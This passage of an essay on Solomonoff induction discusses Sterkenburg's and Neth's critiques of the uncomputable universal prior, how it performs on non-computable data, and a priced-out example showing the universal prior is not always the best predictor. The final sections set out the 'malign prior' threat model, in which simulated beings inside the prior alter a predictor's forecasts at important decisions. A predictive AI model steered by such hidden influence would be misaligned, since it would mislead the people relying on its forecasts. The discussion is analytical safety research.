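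A mixture of only the computable measures also learns every computable source and has no missing probability. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg asks why we should not use this simpler mixture if we accept a predictor that we cannot compute. M has the advantage that we can approximate it from below. If the weights of the simpler mixture add up to 1, it is a measure, and any measure that we can approximate from below is computable. We therefore cannot approximate this mixture from below, because the diagonal argument shows that it is not computable.

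### Neth's dilemma

The usual reply to uncomputability is to treat M as an ideal. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems, one that we can approach by using more computing time.

To make a forecast, we have to stop approximating M at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence it never learns. If no program can decide, we cannot carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some universal machine and some time limit, because we can design the machine to run that predictor before anything else. The advice to approximate M therefore gives us no reason to prefer one computable predictor over another.

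Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study of neural networks by Mingard and colleagues. They chose a network's parameters at random and found that the probability of each Boolean function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by Lempel–Ziv compression. They noted that this resembles Solomonoff induction qualitatively. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that it helps to treat the network's prior as a stand-in for the universal one. He thinks we still have to ask which data suit this particular preference for simplicity.

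In a 2023 article that *Solomonoff induction* summarises, Neth argues that two defences of M are incompatible. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the machine by saying that all tree priors converge on data from a computable source, and the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. But two computable approximations may never converge to each other, even on a computable sequence.

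For example, let p be Laplace's rule and let p′ be an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the distribution that gives the sequence 010101… probability 1. Both are computable. After the first ten bits of this sequence, p gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 and p′ gives it 0.9998. As the sequence continues, the probability p gives the correct bit stays close to 1/2, while the probability p′ gives it tends to 1. Replacing p with p′ would not solve the problem, because p′ also predicts some other sequence poorly, and so does every later improvement.

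All tree priors agree on which events have probability zero. If we accept only approximations that also agree with one another on this, the sequence that defeats one approximation has probability zero under that one and therefore under all the others. We would then be ruling out a computable pattern before seeing any data, which M was supposed to avoid.

It is unclear what would make M, defined with one particular universal machine, the prior of a person or device that can only carry out computable procedures. This is a difficulty for the view that M is our real prior and that the approximations are only calculations.

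A prior can be computable if it only has to compete with a limited class of predictors. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), a commenter proposes mixing all programs up to some length N that run within a time limit T. With equal weights, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any predictor in the class by at most N + 1 bits, so a sequence that the mixture predicts badly is also predicted badly by every predictor in the class. The choice of machine still matters, because it determines which predictors have programs of at most N bits.

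The dilemma mainly concerns M, because the reply about convergence concerns forecasts. But approximating m also loses a guarantee. Any two versions of m agree up to a constant factor, whereas every computable approximation from below falls short of m by arbitrarily large factors on some strings.

### Data without a computable source

Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers every computable source, but it still allows convergence to fail on some random sequences that together have probability zero. Sterkenburg considers the claim that every process in nature is computable hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, does not share the computational limits of statisticians.

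On the path that always moves to the child with the smaller value of M, M never gives the higher probability to the next bit. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can approximate this path as closely as needed, but no ordinary program can compute it.

Comparing M with other predictors requires no assumption about the source of the data. Because M dominates every computable predictor μ, its log loss on any data exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant.

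On the path above, M(x) is at most 2^(−n) at depth n, so M's log loss is at least n. Every computable predictor therefore has a log loss of at least n minus a constant that depends on the predictor, so none beats a fair coin by more than that constant. M's forecasts along the path also tend to 1/2, since otherwise its log loss would exceed the coin's by an unbounded amount.

The comparison depends on log loss. The path is random for the fair coin, so the rule "always guess 0" is right about half the time. Guessing the bit with the higher forecast under M is never right, although M's preference for the wrong bit becomes very slight.

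Sterkenburg accepts that M does nearly as well as every computable predictor but doubts that this makes M the best possible method. If only computable predictors count as possible methods, M is excluded because it is not computable.

Similarly, the string prior m may underestimate the probabilities of strings by an unbounded factor if they come from a distribution that is not lower semicomputable.

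### Reasoners inside the prior

M counts all programs, including those that simulate whole universes. Paul Christiano argued that some of these universes might contain intelligent beings who try to influence people who use M. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, cites Conway's Game of Life as an example of how very simple rules can produce very rich outcomes, and expects beings with preferences to appear in such a universe.

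Wyeth uses the name Predictoria for the universe in which someone uses M, and Adversaria for the universe whose inhabitants try to interfere. These inhabitants simulate Predictoria and reproduce its data up to an important decision, then change what comes next. A program that simulates Adversaria and prints these data agrees with everything the user has seen but predicts a different future.

The outcome depends on which explanation of the data is shorter. Both must specify the laws of physics, the initial conditions and the place in the universe where the data appear. The program for Adversaria must also specify when the change occurs. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws.

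Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that the laws take 300 bits and the initial conditions take 100 bits in each universe. Locating the data takes 200 bits in Predictoria. In Adversaria it takes 150, plus 20 to specify the moment of the change. The totals are 600 bits for the true explanation and 570 for the false one, so the false one has about a billion times as much weight. If locating the data in Adversaria took 190 bits instead, the true explanation would have about a thousand times as much weight.

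The data might be easier to locate in Adversaria because the beings there would simulate only the data of decision-makers. In Predictoria, a program has to pick out one sensor from all the places data could come from, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Wyeth first thought that if M gives significant weight to the possibility of a simulation, we should too. He now thinks M is flawed, because anyone who uses a predictor knows that the predictor is part of the universe, but M gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the data reach a predictor.

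M's error bounds imply that if a 600-bit program produces the true data, we guess wrong at most 600 times by following M. But those errors could fall on the most important decisions, just as the machine V above made its errors at steps we had chosen.

Each false program loses all its weight when the change it predicts does not occur. Wei Dai replies that the beings can start new simulations from the current state of Predictoria, so the threat does not fade. According to Wyeth, each new simulation must still specify the moment of its change, and few moments have short descriptions. At most 2^20 moments, about a million, have 20-bit descriptions. M should therefore eventually learn that such changes do not happen, although the threat could last for many years.

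*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that M is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can neither compute M nor simulate anyone who does. They could still try to influence people who use an approximation of M, but another comment on Wyeth's post points out that a limit on running time would usually exclude even a simulation of our own universe, and simulating a second universe inside the first would take still longer.

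Wyeth adds that Adversaria must have simple laws and produce intelligent life quickly, because a very late moment in its history would take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must also have enough computing power and care about influencing other universes. If several such universes interfere, they may need to coordinate without being able to compute M. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that M is probably not dangerous in practice.

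The argument about M's forecasts also applies to the extension sum and to fixed-horizon forecasts from m. Those methods count only programs that halt, but a program can simulate a universe, print a complete string of data and then halt.
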